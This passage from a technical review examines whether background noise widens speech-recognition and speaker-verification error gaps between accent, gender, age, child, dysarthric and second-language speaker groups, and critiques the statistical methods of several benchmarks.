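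The team also made its reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output, which may favour that recognizer on the original recordings. The meaning of the stated noise level, "−10 dB", is unclear. If it were the SNR, the noise would have ten times the power of the speech. People miss half the words in white noise at an SNR of about −9 dB, so WERs of around 10% would be very surprising. The figure is more likely the level of the noise on some other scale.

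CavaBench, the test of banking assistants in *Mind the Accent Gap*, is better designed to show whether degradation widens gaps between speaker groups. All 90 speakers recorded their requests in a quiet setting, and the developers then degraded the recordings. However, the developers publish WER by accent only as an average over the six conditions.

One version of Qwen3-ASR, which processed audio in one-second pieces as a live assistant has to, had an average WER of 22.2% on Scottish speech and about 13% on the other groups. When the same model received whole recordings, its average WER on Scottish speech was 11.4%, in line with the other groups. The model can evidently recognize Scottish accents, so the gap must come from an interaction between the accent and the way the system splits the audio. The averages don't show whether the gap appears in every condition or only in the noisiest.

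The researchers also counted how often the assistant took exactly the right action, and they report this result for each condition, at least in words. Under most conditions, and with every recognizer, the assistant took the right action least often for a mixed group of Welsh, Northern Irish, Yorkshire, Mancunian and Midlands speakers. Worse sound therefore did not change the ranking of the groups much, but this result doesn't show whether the gaps between them grew.

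### Gender gaps in speaker verification

In speaker verification, a related task, software decides whether two recordings come from the same person. Banks use it to identify callers. Researchers usually measure performance by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared men and women from Common Voice under three types of noise, using twelve verification models.

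On clean recordings, the equal error rates for men and women differed by 0.9 percentage points on average, ignoring which was higher. In noise the average differences were as follows:

| Type of noise | 25 dB | 15 dB | 5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (a steady hiss) | 1.9 points | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Environmental | 1.8 points | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Crosstalk | 1.2 points | 4.9 points | 2.8 points |

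All nine noisy gaps are larger than the clean gap of 0.9 points, but this may not mean that noise widens the gap. The gap does not grow steadily with the noise in any row, and the noisy comparisons rest on 555 trials per gender, compared with 5,000 for the clean one. Random error is about three times as large with the smaller number, and because Kamel and colleagues ignore the direction of each difference, this error can only add to the average. If the clean gap were due entirely to chance, chance would produce a gap of about 2.6 points in the smaller tests, and seven of the nine noisy gaps are below that.

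The types of noise are also uncertain, because the available software draws environmental noise and crosstalk from the same folder and uses a hiss instead if the files are missing. Kamel and colleagues acknowledge these problems and present the figures as descriptive.

Kamel and colleagues also divided each model's gap in noise by its gap on clean recordings, keeping the signs. Some clean gaps were as small as 0.04 points, so the ratios ranged from −158 to +194. Such ratios are almost useless for measuring the effect of noise, and Kamel and colleagues recommend reporting absolute gaps instead. The max/min ratio is more stable because its denominator is an error rate rather than a difference between two error rates, but it has a milder form of the same problem when a model makes almost no errors on the best-served group.

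### Children, older adults and speakers with other speech patterns

Few studies compare the groups that might suffer most from bad sound with other speakers in both good and bad conditions. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reviews work on recordings from family homes. In one study, the average WER was 17% where the SNR was between 12 and 24 dB, and 62% where it was between −9 and −4 dB. In another, WERs were 30% to 37% for adults and 21% to 111% for children, with the highest rates for the youngest. The first study separates quiet from noisy recordings and the second separates children from adults, but neither compares children with adults at different noise levels.

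*Self-Supervised Models for Phoneme Recognition* (2025) comes closer, with children reading aloud in real classrooms. It counts errors in individual speech sounds at three noise levels:

| Recognizer | Above 25 dB | 10 to 25 dB | Below 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with CTC | 14.6% | 24.6% | 40.6% |
| WavLM base+ | 13.4% | 21.7% | 31.6% |

WavLM, whose pretraining included noisy and overlapping speech, lost less accuracy in noise. On full sentences, its error rate was slightly higher than the other model's in quiet classrooms (12.5% against 10.6%) but lower in loud ones (26.8% against 30.0%). Testing only in a quiet room would therefore have favored the model that did worse in loud classrooms. The study did not test adults reading the same texts in the same noise, so it cannot show whether noise reduces accuracy more for children than for adults. *Kid-Whisper* (2023) adapted Whisper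 to children's speech and narrowed the gap with adults, but left classroom noise to future work.

Results for older adults are just as incomplete. Fair-Speech stops at age 65, and how its oldest group compares with younger ones depends on the recognizer. On clean speech, people aged 46 to 65 had the highest WER of any age group with Whisper medium, at 11.8%, and the lowest with the larger Qwen3-ASR model, at 2.8%. A noise test with only one of these systems could give a misleading picture of how error rates vary with age.

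Dysarthria, a group of disorders that weaken control of the muscles used in speaking, raises word error rate (WER) so much that the apparent effect of noise depends heavily on the measure used. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) cites WERs that often exceed 30% for moderate cases and 60% for severe ones. If noise made a recognizer lose a fifth of the words it had got right, WER would rise from 60% to 68% for a speaker with severe dysarthria and from 5% to 24% for a typical speaker. The dysarthric speaker would seem less affected, whether we compared the increases in WER or the ratios of noisy to clean WER, yet the recognizer would get only about a third of their words right. Kamel and colleagues tested dysarthric speech through telephone codecs, but their comparison speakers came from a different collection, so they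 do not treat the difference as an effect of the disorder.

Second-language speakers have had more attention. Kim, Chernyak and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, tested four recognizers on such speech. Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners, but its transcripts differed substantially from theirs, especially when the noise was loud. The study compares recognizers with human listeners, and measuring a gap between speaker groups would require native speakers in the same noise. Fair-Speech is poorly suited to measuring this gap because the ethnic makeup of its native English speakers raises their error rates. In the tests by Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper large-v3's WER on clean audio was 8.2% for native English speakers and 3.8% for native Mandarin speakers.

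Researchers could make some of the missing comparisons by regrouping existing transcripts, without running any recognizer again. The recordings in the 216 runs by Ginjala and colleagues are also labelled for age and gender and, in Fair-Speech, for first language and income. The team analysed these attributes on clean speech but published how results changed under degradation only for ethnicity and accent.
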